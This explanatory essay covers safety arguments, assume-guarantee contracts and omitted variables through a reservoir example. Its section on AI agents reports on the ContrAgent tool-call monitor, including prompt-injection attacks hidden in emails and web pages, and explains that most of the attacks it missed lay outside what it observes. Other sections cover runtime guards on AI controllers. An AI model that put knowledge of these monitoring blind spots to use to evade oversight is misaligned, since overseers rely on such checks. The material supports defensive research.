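Researchers can also assign probabilities to the strength of a hidden variable. *The impossible confounder* does this for a Covid-19 vaccine study in which vaccinated people had 8 per cent of the risk of unvaccinated people. Even with very permissive assumptions, the probability that a confounder could explain the result was 3.9 per cent. That figure depends on the ranges the researchers allowed, and they could draw on decades of epidemiology to choose them.

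Otherwise the numbers have to come from expert judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that relying on judgement is common in risk management, where probabilities are often imprecise and contested, and unavoidable when doing nothing is itself a choice. This is a good reason to use such estimates, but it doesn't justify trusting a certificate that reports them to several decimal places.

The hardest input to estimate is P(X | ¬A), the risk if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues suggest working backwards from the risk people would accept. They illustrate this with a limit of 1,000 expected deaths for the Large Hadron Collider, where a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people. The product of P(¬A) and P(X | ¬A) must be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument has only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent.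 They saw no grounds for such confidence without a further argument. For the reservoir, suppose the town accepts a one in a million chance of a flood per year and the engineer puts the chance of a serious omission at one in a thousand. She then needs reasons to believe that the annual chance of a flood would be at most one in a thousand even with such an omission. She can't get those reasons from the model that contains the omission.

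## How can assumptions about the environment be stated and enforced?

The three-line proof applies to the reservoir only while the inflow stays between 0 and 3. An engineer who cannot establish that limit from her own model can still write it down as an assumption, find someone who will take responsibility for keeping it true, and watch the river for signs that it has been broken. For the first two tasks, computer scientists have a formal tool called a contract, which states what a component assumes about its environment and what it guarantees if the assumption holds.

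Contracts grew out of methods for proving programs correct, in which a programmer states what must be true before a program runs and what will be true afterwards. This is not enough when several programs run at once and can interfere with each other. Tsay (2000), in *Compositional Verification in Linear-Time Temporal Logic*, credits Misra and Chandy, Jones, and Lamport with extending the idea to such programs in the early 1980s. In Jones's rely-guarantee method, a programmer states the limits her program relies on others to respect when they change shared variables, and what her program guarantees in return. Abadi and Lamport later worked out rules for combining such specifications.

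Engineers have since applied contracts to cars and aircraft, whose makers buy parts from many suppliers. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) combines the various versions of contracts in one theory. It describes contracts as a technical counterpart to legal agreements between companies, because a contract makes one party responsible for each condition.

### The reservoir's contract

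Call a complete record of inflows and levels over time a behaviour. The reservoir's contract then consists of two sets of behaviours:

- A, the assumption, contains those in which the inflow never exceeds 3.
- G, the guarantee, contains those in which the level never exceeds 10.

Let M be the set of behaviours that the reservoir and its controller can produce. They satisfy the contract if M ∩ A ⊆ G, meaning that every possible behaviour with acceptable inflows also has acceptable levels. The three-line proof shows that they do.

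One contract refines another if it assumes less and guarantees more. Suppose the controller opens the gate at a level of 6 instead of 7. The new contract assumes only that the inflow is at most 3.5, and guarantees a level of at most 10 at the start and at most 9.5 from then on. The guarantee holds because a level below 6 rises to less than 9.5 and a level of 10 falls to 9.5. An engineer can therefore install the new controller without rechecking anything that relied on the old contract.

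### Combining two dams

Suppose all the reservoir's water comes from an upstream dam whose operators promise to release at most 3, whatever happens. Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, give the formula for combining two contracts:

C₁ ‖ C₂ = ((A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), G₁ ∩ G₂).

Before using it, the engineer adds to each guarantee every behaviour in which its assumption fails, because the component owes nothing in those cases. For the two dams:

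1. A₁ ∩ A₂ contains the behaviours in which the inflow never exceeds 3, since the upstream dam assumes nothing.
2. G₁ ∩ G₂ contains those in which the inflow never exceeds 3 and the level never exceeds 10.
3. Everything outside G₁ ∩ G₂ includes every behaviour in which the inflow does exceed 3.
4. The sets in lines 1 and 3 together cover all behaviours, so the combined system assumes nothing.

The upstream promise replaces the assumption about the inflow. If that promise depended on something else, such as rainfall in the mountains, the combined contract would have to include an assumption about that.

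Incer and colleagues also describe a reverse calculation, the quotient, which gives the contract that a missing component has to meet. If the contract for the whole valley must guarantee a level at or below 10 without making any assumptions, the quotient requires the rest of the valley to keep the inflow at or below 3. The calculation doesn't identify who should meet that requirement.

The calculation also depends on how the components connect. Suppose a stream that neither contract mentions joins the river between the two dams and adds up to 0.5. The upstream operators can then keep their promise while the inflow reaches 3.5, which raises a level of 6.9 to 10.4.

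### Promises that depend on each other

Now suppose the upstream operators weaken their promise, agreeing to release at most 3 only as long as this dam never releases more than 3. The original controller releases 4 at levels of 7 or more, which frees them from the promise. If they then send 5 when the level is 10, the level rises to 10 + 5 − 4 = 11. Neither side has broken its contract, because each side's assumption has failed.

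The engineer could switch to a rule that releases 3 at levels from 7 to 10, and 4 only in an emergency, when the level is above 10. She can then promise to release no more than 3 as long as the inflow is no more than 3. Each side's promise depends on the other's, and she wants to conclude that both will hold. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) note that such mutual dependence is a known source of unsound proofs.

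The reasoning is sound if each promise holds for at least one step longer than the promise it depends on. Suppose the upstream operators base today's release on this dam's releases up to yesterday. The controller bases its release on the current level, which depends on inflows up to yesterday. Then:

1. On the first day the level is at most 10, so the controller releases at most 3. It has not yet released too much, so the upstream operators also release at most 3.
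2. If both promises have held up to some day, the level is still at most 10 the next day. The controller again releases at most 3, and so do the upstream operators.
3. Both promises therefore hold every day.

Tsay traces this principle to Misra and Chandy. The time lag is essential. Suppose the engineer adds a flow sensor that opens the gate fully as soon as the inflow exceeds 3, and the upstream operators watch the gate on a camera. An inflow of 5 and a release of 4 can then occur on the same day, each permitted because of the other, and step 2 no longer works.

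The wording of a contract matters for the same reason. The statement "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee" can be true of a whole record even when the component breaks its guarantee before the assumption fails. If the level passes its guaranteed limit of 10 on Monday and the inflow passes its assumed limit of 3 on Tuesday, the assumption is false for the whole record, so the statement counts as true. Abadi and Lamport therefore recommend requiring the guarantee to hold for at least one step longer than the assumption.

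Even this doesn't help with promises that something will eventually happen. Abadi and Lamport's *Conjoining Specifications* (1995) describes two processes that repeatedly copy each other's variable, with both variables starting at 0. Each process guarantees that its variable stays at 0 as long as the other's does, so both stay at 0. Each also guarantees that its variable will eventually be 1 if the other's eventually is, but neither ever becomes 1. Similarly, two water companies that each promise to repair a shared channel once the other has started could wait forever. Neither would break its promise on any particular day, so there is no first violation for the proof to rule out.

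Maier's *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* shows that any compositional rule for circular reasoning that never proves a false conclusion will fail to prove some true ones.

### When the assumption is false, impossible or missing

A contract guarantees nothing once its assumption fails, even slightly. If the inflow reaches 3.01 for one step, the contract permits any level. The actual reservoir might still stay at a safe level, but the engineer would need another argument to show it.

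An impossible assumption is harder to notice because the proof still succeeds. Suppose one team assumes that the inflow never exceeds 3, and another adds the assumption that it is at least 4 on weekdays, because the turbines need that much to run. No river can meet both assumptions, so A is empty. M ∩ A ⊆ G then holds for every G, and the engineers could prove even that the level is always zero.

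Computer scientists call such a proof vacuous, and some vacuous proofs are easy to detect. PyCASSE's *Assume-Guarantee (A/G) Contracts*, a guide to a software tool, defines three conditions that engineers can check:

| Condition | What it requires | Met by the contradictory contract? |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible | Some behaviour satisfies the assumption | No |
| Consistent | Some behaviour satisfies the guarantee, counting those in which the assumption fails | Yes |
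| Feasible | Some behaviour satisfies both | No |

These checks do not catch an assumption that is possible but never true of the river in question, such as an inflow of exactly 0 in every step. To find such an assumption, the engineer can search the records for a week when the assumption held, inflows were high, and the reservoir level was near 10. If she can't find one, the contract may be irrelevant to how the reservoir runs.

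An assumption can also be missing, as it was for the Ariane 5 software, whose specification left out the new rocket's trajectory. Benveniste and colleagues regard incomplete descriptions of a part's environment as a recurring cause of failures between companies and their suppliers. Their examples include failure modes that nobody listed and interference through shared resources. They argue that writing contracts exposes hidden assumptions. But an engineer can write an assumption only using variables she has thought of, so a contract about inflows and levels cannot describe the stream between the dams or the town below them.

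### Monitors and fallbacks

Engineers can check an assumption while the system runs and switch to a backup if it fails. The reservoir's inflow in each step is h′ − h + u, so a simple program can calculate it from the gauge and the gate and raise an alarm when it exceeds 3.

The alarm may come too late, because with the original controller a surge of 5 can push the level past 10 in one step, before the program detects the surge. A monitor is useful only if the system has enough margin for the backup to act. Suppose the controller instead opens the gate at 5, which keeps ordinary levels below 8. A surge of 5 then leaves the level below 10, and the engineer has one step to telephone the upstream dam. A second surge right after the first could raise the level almost to 11.

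The backup must also be safe in the conditions that triggered the alarm. Stopping is usually safe for a train, but shutting a reservoir's gate during a surge makes the reservoir fill faster. *Contracts of Reactivity*, by Phan-Minh and Murray, builds a theory of contracts around how a system reacts to failures. The reservoir's engineer could write a second, weaker guarantee for inflows between 3 and 5, for example that operators will sound a siren in the town within one step.

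Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a similar arrangement for systems with AI components. They doubt that anyone can yet assure the behaviour of such a component directly, so they would surround it with simpler guards, ideally ones built and checked by conventional methods. The safety case for the whole system then needs only weak assumptions about the AI. However, a guard for a self-driving car has to know where the other vehicles are, and it usually needs machine learning to find out. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest guarding the guards in turn with simpler or different systems.

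### Operating domains for automated vehicles

Makers of automated vehicles state many of their assumptions as an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a vehicle is designed to drive itself. The conditions may include road types, speeds, times of day and weather. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on language-model agents, cites ISO 34503, a 2023 standard that provides terms for describing these domains.

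In a contract, the operating domain is the assumption and safe driving is the guarantee. A vehicle can easily enforce some of its limits, by staying within a mapped area and below a certain speed. It can only monitor conditions such as fog or ice, and its sensors may work worst in those conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby list "micro-ODDs", much narrower operating domains, among the ways to reduce how much a guard relies on machine-learned perception.

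Like any other assumption, a domain defined by roads and weather covers only the conditions it specifies. Those conditions don't include whether a person is trapped beneath the car, so the Cruise robotaxi could have been within such a domain while it dragged the pedestrian.

The domain of a learned world model could be the situations for which it has enough data. Delgrange proposes treating the relation between the model and the real environment as a contract that the agent keeps up to date. A verifier would mark rarely visited areas as uncertified and reject a new policy when the safety margin became too small. The warehouse robot would then have to avoid the shortcut with the forklifts or learn more about it first. This is a research proposal without experimental results. It also uses gaps in the data to find where the model is weak, which would not help with the town, because there can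 be plenty of data about the reservoir and none about the town.

### Contracts for AI agents

Programs increasingly hand decisions to language models, for example which tool to use or whether to approve a request. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examines 496 such handovers in 40 popular open-source systems. In 48 per cent of them, the model's output affects which instructions the program runs next, or is itself executed. In 71 per cent, only the program or another model uses the output. An ordinary function can be written so that its output always meets a guarantee, but according to the study, a guarantee about a language model's output holds only where the surrounding program checks it.

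*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a monitor that performs such checks. It watches an agent's tool calls, the commands through which the agent acts on other systems. A contract might require approval before any refund and limit refunds to 42 dollars. If the agent tries to refund 50 dollars, the monitor blocks the call. It reports a failed assumption separately from a broken guarantee, so an operator can tell whether to look at the environment or the agent.

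In one test, agents handled customer-service tasks in seven areas, including banking and healthcare. The stated policy permitted some tasks and forbade others:

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Policy included in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

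With a weaker model, putting the policy in the instructions blocked only 45 per cent of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98 per cent. Two of the researchers work at the company whose software ContrAgent was originally based on, so an independent test would be useful.

ContrAgent did less well when the danger did not depend on explicit rules. On 571 recorded conversations, 301 of them unsafe, 97 per cent of its warnings were correct, and it caught 87 per cent of the unsafe cases, missing about 39. Xiao and colleagues explain that recognising these depended on the meaning of what happened, which a fixed check on tool calls cannot judge.

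Another test used recorded attacks in which someone had hidden instructions in the emails or web pages that an agent reads. Without the monitor, 18.0 per cent of the attacks succeeded, compared with 5.3 per cent when it used contracts written without knowledge of the attacks. In 82 per cent of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, the agent made no malicious tool call. For example, an attacker could get the agent to put something harmful in its reply. Most of the missed attacks were therefore outside the boundary of what the monitor could observe, so stricter rules about tool calls would not have caught them.

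ContrAgent verifies that a sequence of tool calls obeys a set of formulas. Xiao and colleagues had a language model draft the formulas from policy documents, translated each one back into plain language for people to review, and checked the set for contradictions. They assume that the formulas express what the policy's writers meant and that the harm they want to prevent happens through tool calls. For the recorded attacks, they also took the list of legitimate recipients from the benchmark's reference data. An operator would have to compile that list herself.

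Other researchers attach probabilities to contracts because learned components rarely behave perfectly. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with such components, calculates the probability that a system's behaviour satisfies "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee". A run in which the assumption fails counts as a success. Suppose a car brakes in time in 90 per cent of the runs that meet its assumption. If 60 per cent of runs meet it, the probability of satisfying the contract is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 94 per cent. If only 10 per cent meet it, the probability rises to 99 per cent, although the car is no better at braking. An engineer therefore also needs to know how often the assumption held, and how often the guarantee held when it did. Both figures depend on how well the runs represent the roads where people will use the car.

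## How can one test whether a safety conclusion survives a larger model?

An engineer can write contracts only about variables in her model, but she can add another variable and try the proof again. If the conclusion no longer holds, leaving out that variable mattered. If it still holds, she has ruled out one way the smaller model could have led her to a wrong conclusion. Loui suggested this test for decisions, and Savage's ideal reasoner would always pass it.

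### Adding the upstream operators

Take the upstream operators who respond to a release of u by adding k · u to the inflow. If the rest of the inflow, v, is between 0 and 3, the reservoir proof runs as follows:

1. If h is between 7 and 10, the gate releases 4 and the response adds 4k. The next level is h + v + 4k − 4, which is at most 9 + 4k.
2. If h is below 7, the gate stays shut and there is no response. The next level is less than 7 + 3 = 10, as before.
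3. So the level stays at or below 10 whenever 9 + 4k is at most 10, which means that k is at most 1/4.

The conclusion is false for any k above 1/4. When the level is 10 and v is 3, the inflow of 3 + 4k exceeds the release of 4, so the level rises to 9 + 4k, which is over the limit. With k at 1/2, as in the earlier example, the level can keep rising even with the gate wide open, so no gate rule can keep it within the limit.

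The engineer still doesn't know how the operators behave, but she now only needs to show that k is at most 1/4. The test also distinguishes between gate rules that looked equally good. Under the rule that releases 3 to spare the town, the next level can reach 10 + 3k, so that rule fails for every k above zero.

Passing the test shows only that the conclusion survives the addition as she wrote it. Suppose the operators respond one step late. The level is 8, the gate has just opened, and v is 2.9, so the next level is 6.9. The gate shuts, but the response to the earlier release now arrives, and the level can reach 6.9 + 3 + 4k. With k at 1/4, that is 10.9, which is an overflow. For any k above zero, the tank can overflow if the level is close enough to 7 when the gate shuts, because line 2 of the proof has no slack. Opening the gate at 6 instead of 7 makes the system safe for every k up to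 1/4.

### Refining a model that already covers everything

Programs that verify computer hardware run a similar-looking loop. In 2000, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, described one for designs with too many states to check individually:

1. The tool builds a coarse model by merging states that satisfy the same conditions in the design. This model allows everything the design can do, and usually more.
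2. The tool checks the specification on the coarse model. If the specification holds there, it also holds for the design, as with any simulation relation, and the tool stops.
3. Otherwise, the check produces a counterexample, a sequence of coarse states that violates the specification. The tool tries to reproduce it in the design. If it succeeds, it reports a real fault.
4. If it fails, the counterexample is a false alarm caused by the merging. The tool splits one of the merged states so that the sequence is no longer possible, then returns to step 2.

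In one example, a traffic light goes from red to green to yellow and back to red, and the specification requires that it always turns red again. The coarse model merges green and yellow into "go". Because green leads to yellow, "go" can follow "go", so the coarse model allows the light to stay in "go" forever. Splitting "go" back into green and yellow removes this false alarm. On a Fujitsu chip design of about 10,000 lines, which two other tools had failed to verify, this method of splitting merged states needed three refinements and found a subtle error.

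Clarke and colleagues also describe an earlier method by Robert Kurshan that leaves variables out altogether. It keeps the parts of the design closest to the specification and lets every other variable take any value at any step. If this causes a false alarm, it puts some variables back. Omitting variables this way is safe because "any value" includes the true one. But the method requires the complete design, which lists every variable and its possible values, and the engineer has no such list for the valley.

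Enlarging a model by refinement only removes excess behaviours, so a successful proof still holds. Enlarging it by moving from k = 0 to k = 1/2 adds behaviours that the original model lacked, so a proof that succeeded before can fail. Counterexamples from failed proofs also guide refinement, but a model with a serious omission may pass the first check, leaving no counterexample to suggest where to look.

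### When several models agree

Another approach is to build several different models and see whether they lead to the same conclusion. The biologist Richard Levins recommended this in 1966 for the study of populations, where every model contains large simplifications. He argued that if models with different simplifications agree, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

Philosophers call this robustness analysis. Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen credit William Wimsatt with identifying, in 1981, the questions philosophers still debate about it, including when it is informative. Michael Weisberg later described its product as a conditional claim that, other things being equal, the result follows if the models' shared structure is present.

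Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that agreement among models is not empirical evidence and helps only in unusual circumstances. Houkes and Vaesen likewise argue in *Robust!* that checking for such agreement may have little or no value for evaluating models.

For safety, the main difficulty is that the models can share an omission. Suppose one reservoir model uses hourly steps, another uses daily steps, and a third treats the inflow as random. All three put the highest level below 10, and all three assume that the inflow doesn't respond to the gate. Their agreement is good evidence that the step length doesn't matter, but it is no evidence about k, the strength of the inflow's response to the gate, because all three set k to zero. Testing that assumption requires at least one model with a nonzero k, and someone has to think of including it.

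### How well do people notice what is missing?

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave college students a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start, and asked how many of every 100 starting failures each branch would cause. One group saw the full tree, which had six named branches and one for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches missing. All three groups read in the instructions that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

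If people had allowed for the missing branches, the share they gave to "other" would have grown by whatever the full-tree group had assigned to those branches. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report these results, together with those of a repeat with professional mechanics:

| Group | Missing branches | Share given to "other" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
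| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as the students. That seems slightly harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41 per cent of the missing share into "other", while the two student groups moved 16 and 28 per cent. But the mechanics' groups were small, and the mechanics still overlooked more than half of what was missing. The "correct" shares come from other people's estimates, not from repair records, so the experiment measures people's consistency, not their accuracy.

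A second study repeated the result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree judged starting failures from all causes to be less likely. This finding matters more for safety because it means an incomplete list can lower the estimate of the total risk as well as distort its parts.

Since people don't reliably notice gaps in a model, an engineer looking for things to add might work from a list of past oversights, such as the one by Slovic and colleagues. It includes failures with a common cause, such as a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables were not kept apart. It also includes people's responses to safety measures. Dams and levees make floods rarer but encourage building on the flood plain, and Slovic and colleagues cite a finding that average yearly losses ended up higher than before. Suppose a dam reduces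 floods from one in 10 years to one in 50, but new houses make each flood ten times as costly. The average yearly loss then doubles, but a model with a fixed number of houses would show it falling by four fifths.

### How much lies outside the boundary?

In most fields, nobody can measure what a boundary leaves out, but life-cycle assessment is a partial exception. It adds up the energy used or pollution emitted in making a product, including by its suppliers, their suppliers, and so on. The usual method, process analysis, covers only the main processes and some important suppliers. Researchers call what it misses truncation error.

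They can estimate this error because governments publish tables of what each industry buys from every other. Let A contain these purchases per dollar of output, and let Q be the energy each industry uses directly per dollar. The total energy per dollar of product is

Q + QA + QA² + QA³ + … = Q(I − A)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. Each term on the left adds one more round of suppliers, and the formula on the right includes them all.

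Lenzen and Dey (2000), in *Truncation error in embodied energy analyses of basic iron and steel products*, applied this to Australian steel. The contributions inside the boundary of a recent process analysis came to 19 megajoules per kilogram, but the total including those outside it was 40.1. Lenzen (2000), in *Errors in Conventional and Input-Output-based Life-Cycle Inventories*, found that truncation error depends on the product but can be around 50 per cent.

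Widening the boundary helps some industries much more than others. For Australian electricity, the missing share of energy falls from 17 per cent with no suppliers included to 2 per cent with three rounds of suppliers. For banking, it falls from almost 100 per cent to 47 per cent. Lenzen points out in *Uncertainty in IO-based LCI* that these differences can make comparisons misleading even when both products have the same boundary. Suppose a plastic bottle needs 10 units of energy inside the boundary and a glass one needs 9. If the plastic figure is 80 per cent complete and the glass figure 60 per cent, the totals are 12.5 and 15, so the ranking reverses.

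The wider model is also coarser, because it treats every firm in an industry as average. Yang and colleagues argued in 2017 that this could cancel the benefit of including more suppliers. *Hybrid life cycle assessment (LCA) will likely yield more accurate results* concludes, however, that in economies resembling real ones, leaving suppliers out (truncation) causes more error than this averaging. In *Truncation Error Estimates in Process Life Cycle Assessment Using Input-Output Analysis*, Ward, Wenz and colleagues (2018) note that most estimates of truncation error rely on an artificially constructed complete system. They find that these estimates vary considerably with modelling choices, and that stricter rules for what to leave out reduce the error only a little.

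Safety engineers have no table of all hazards, but they can check a model against an accident rate, which includes accidents from causes nobody listed. Slovic and colleagues noted in 1980 that about one new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir was first filled, although engineers typically didn't calculate a probability of failure. If an engineer's fault tree for a new dam gives one in 10,000, either her dam is much safer than most or her tree is missing most of the ways dams fail. A new kind of machine has no such record for comparison.

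### When to stop adding

The engineer can't enlarge her model forever. To decide when to stop, she can estimate how much remains undiscovered, using a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited largely to Alan Turing. Suppose the reservoir's staff have reported 200 near misses of 30 kinds, and 12 of these kinds have occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next near miss will be of a new kind is 12/200, or 6 per cent. The reasoning is that a report picked at random from the 200 has a 12/200 chance of being the only one of its kind, and so of looking new compared with the other 199.

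This assumes that future near misses arise in the same way as past ones and that staff recognise and report them. It also estimates how often something new will happen, not how bad it will be. A kind of accident that occurs once in a century contributes almost nothing to the 6 per cent, even if it destroys the dam.

The estimate is less reliable when the reports come from reviewers instead of events. If five reviewers with the same training each list the same eight hazards, no hazard appears only once, so the estimate is zero. But the reviewers may all have learned from the same pruned tree, and so may all have missed the hazards it leaves out.

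The engineer might instead stop when further additions barely change the result. This assumes that later changes will shrink quickly. If the last round of suppliers in a life-cycle study added 4 units and each further round adds 75 per cent as much as the one before, the remaining rounds add another 12. If each adds 25 per cent as much, they add only 1.3. The rule suits a safety verdict even less, because the verdict can stay the same through ten additions and change with the eleventh. Tracking the margin, such as how far the reservoir's highest possible level is below the safe limit, is more informative, but a single new dependence can still eliminate it.

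Reviewers can also estimate how many omissions they have missed by having a colleague remove known variables from the model before they search it. Suppose the colleague removes 20 variables, and the reviewers find 15 of them along with 9 genuine omissions. If they are equally good at finding both kinds, there were about 12 genuine omissions, and about 3 remain. The genuine ones are probably harder to find, since somebody had already thought of the other 20, so 3 is probably too low.

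The same test could score AI systems that propose missing variables. Such systems could make the search take much less effort, though most of the language models that Djaffal and colleagues tested also left out a lot in open-ended situations. A fair score would also have to count useless suggestions, because a system that proposed every variable it could name would restore all 20.

Finally, she can stop when another addition would cost more than it is worth. If checking one costs $10,000 and an undetected fault would cost $5 million, the check is worthwhile if its chance of finding such a fault is more than one in 500. But she doesn't know that chance, and her success rate so far is a guide only if the omissions she has yet to consider resemble the ones she has already found. Loui accepts that deliberation sometimes ends because time runs out, and that at some point "one has to take one's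 chances". That is reasonable for a man who needs to rent a car today, but the engineer may be able to keep the automatic controller switched off while she continues to look.

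## What would a conservative boundary look like, and what would it cost?

If an engineer can't predict how an omitted variable will behave, she can replace it with the set of all its possible behaviors and prove that her system is safe under every one of them. This is called over-approximation, and the reservoir proof already uses it for the inflow.

The price is that a larger set rules out more designs. Let W be a set of possibilities and Safe(W) the set of control rules that are safe for all of them. If W′ contains everything in W and more, then

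Safe(W′) ⊆ Safe(W),

because a rule that passes the longer test also passes the shorter one. Adding possibilities never makes a new rule available, and it can eliminate all the existing ones.

### The price at the reservoir

Suppose all the engineer knows is that the inflow never exceeds some number m. She wants a rule that releases 4 at or above a threshold level T and nothing below it. The rule has to pass two tests:

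1. Below T the gate is shut, so the next level is less than T + m. This stays within the limit of 10 if T is at most 10 − m.
2. At or above T the gate is open, so the next level is at most 10 + m − 4. This stays within the limit if m is at most 4.

If m is 3, the threshold can stay at 7, as in the original rule. If m is 4, the threshold has to drop to 6, so the engineer loses one unit of storage. If the inflow can stay above 4 indefinitely, no threshold passes the second test, and the cautious model rules out every way of running the gate. That includes keeping it shut, which floods the reservoir sooner.

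Knowing more about the inflow can make some rules usable again. Suppose the inflow can reach 5 for at most two steps in a row, and then stays at or below 3 for at least three steps. If the level starts below 7, a threshold of 4 is safe. From just below 4, two steps of inflow at 5 raise the level to just below 9 and then just below 10, and three steps at 3 or less with the gate open bring it back below 7.

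The cost falls on the people who use the water. Suppose the river in fact delivers 1 unit in every step and the reservoir starts empty:

| What the engineer assumes about the inflow | Highest safe threshold | Average level once the reservoir has filled |
|---|---|---|
| Never above 3 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Never above 4 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Up to 5, in short surges with gaps between them | 4 | 2.5 |
| Can stay above 4 indefinitely | None | – |

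Widening the boundary uses up the same slack. To protect the town, the engineer has to limit releases to 3, and the second test then requires m to be at most 3. She can protect the town if the inflow never exceeds 3, or allow for an inflow of 4 if nobody lives downstream, but she can't do both.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building a world model by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. The reservoir examples are illustrations:

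| Level | World model | At the reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and software | A controller trained on old gauge readings |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | A neural network that predicts the next level |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models they already trust | A program that proposes many models of the valley, including the hydrologists' own |
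| 3 | One or more causal models that human experts have fully audited | Equations that hydrologists have checked line by line |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | Flow equations with proven error bounds |
| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in all possible worlds | A proof that the program never commands a release above 3 |

The ranking concerns how far people can trust a model, not how much of the world it covers. A Level 3 model can omit the upstream dam if none of the auditors has heard of it. A Level 2 generator might propose a dam that nobody had thought of, although its other proposals would be harder to trust.

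Dalrymple and colleagues think engineers can build adequate models by hand where they know or control the environment, as with aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this would work for systems that interact directly with the economy or sensitive ecosystems. One system can also mix levels, such as Level 5 for its sensors and something much weaker for its dealings with society, but a guarantee that depends on both parts is only as good as the weaker one.

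### People as sets of behaviours

Human behaviour is the hardest thing to put in such a model. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a model of people that was both accurate and interpretable would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They propose using nondeterminism instead, so that the model gives each person a set of possible behaviours, as the reservoir model allows a set of inflows.

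This works well for the operators of the upstream dam, because the size of their outlets limits how much water they can release. If the river's natural flow is at most 2 and the outlets can add at most 2, a threshold of 6 is safe. In a reply to Omohundro's *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics* (2024), Jobst Heitzig recommends this sort of worst-case approach. He doubts that probabilistic models suit human behaviour or unique large-scale events. He also says it is unclear what a guarantee about a model guarantees, since every model is wrong to some extent.

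People's reactions to what they read have no physical limit like the one an outlet pipe puts on flow. Suppose an AI system writes flood warnings, and the set of possible residents includes one who drives into the flood whatever the warning says, or even without a warning. Then nothing the system does is safe, including sending no message. To get any use from the system, the engineer has to exclude some reactions, and choosing which ones requires the understanding of psychology that the set was supposed to make unnecessary.

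A different specification can reduce the problem, such as Ammann's example of limiting the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. The resident who would have driven into the flood anyway then no longer counts against the warning, but the engineer still has to rule out residents who would have stayed at home if the warning hadn't alarmed them.

### Four ways to make caution cheaper

The engineer can restrict where and when the system operates. If the automatic controller runs only in the dry season, when the inflow stays at or below 3, its threshold can remain at 7. This helps with influences whose range she knows varies by place or season, but not with a dam she has never heard of, which may open in any month, or with the town, which is there all year.

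She can also restrict what the system can do, which is the only one of the four options that can prevent harms nobody has listed. A gate that can't open beyond 3 protects the town even if the engineers don't know the town exists, though they would have chosen a safe limit by luck. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI hardware that works only in one place or for a limited time. For a system that gives answers, a stricter version is to accept only problems with a single correct solution and require a proof that the answer is correct. The system can then only give that answer or decline, so it has at most one bit with which to influence anyone. However, this rules out much valuable work, such as writing or design, that has no single correct solution.

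A third option is a short horizon. Dalrymple and colleagues describe certifying a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless somebody verifies it again. No rule can prevent a flood indefinitely with an inflow of 5, but from a level of 6 with the gate open, the level rises to 7, 8, 9 and 10, so a four-step certificate is valid. It is useful if four steps are enough to close the upstream dam. Otherwise the engineer learns only when the flood will come. Short certificates suit slow changes better, such as new houses on the flood plain, because she can update the model before each renewal.

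The last option is a monitor with a safe fallback, which can respond to an omitted influence once it shows up in something the monitor measures. The same arrangement can remove the need to analyse the AI system at all. Suppose an AI system runs the gate to store as much water as possible, and the backup simply releases 4. Before each step, a small program checks whether the level could pass 10 if the inflow were m. It accepts the AI system's chosen release u only if

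h + m − u ≤ 10,

and otherwise it uses the backup. With m at 3, the AI system may keep the gate shut at levels up to 7, and with m at 4, up to 6. These are the same thresholds as before, but nobody has had to prove anything about the AI system. The check and the backup both rely on m, though, so a large enough surge from a missing dam defeats them together.

### Can anyone build the models?

Sceptics point out that manufacturers don't offer proofs that their DNA synthesisers and drones can't cause harm, although such a proof would be profitable. Engineers who use formal verification usually prove something much narrower. For the Perseverance mission to Mars, they verified properties of the lander's software, but nobody proved that the spacecraft would land safely.

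Another objection is that proving a program resists attack requires reasoning only about that program, but proving it can't harm other systems requires knowing how all of those systems can fail. A sequence of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown fault in a database on the other side of the world, and to exclude this a programmer would need a model of every database the program can reach. The problem of omitted harms therefore arises even in digital systems, which are in principle fully known and much better understood than biology.

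Weaker, probabilistic guarantees may not be enough when somebody is trying to cause harm. If a synthesiser wrongly accepts a dangerous order 1 per cent of the time, and attempts are independent, a person who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of having at least one order accepted.

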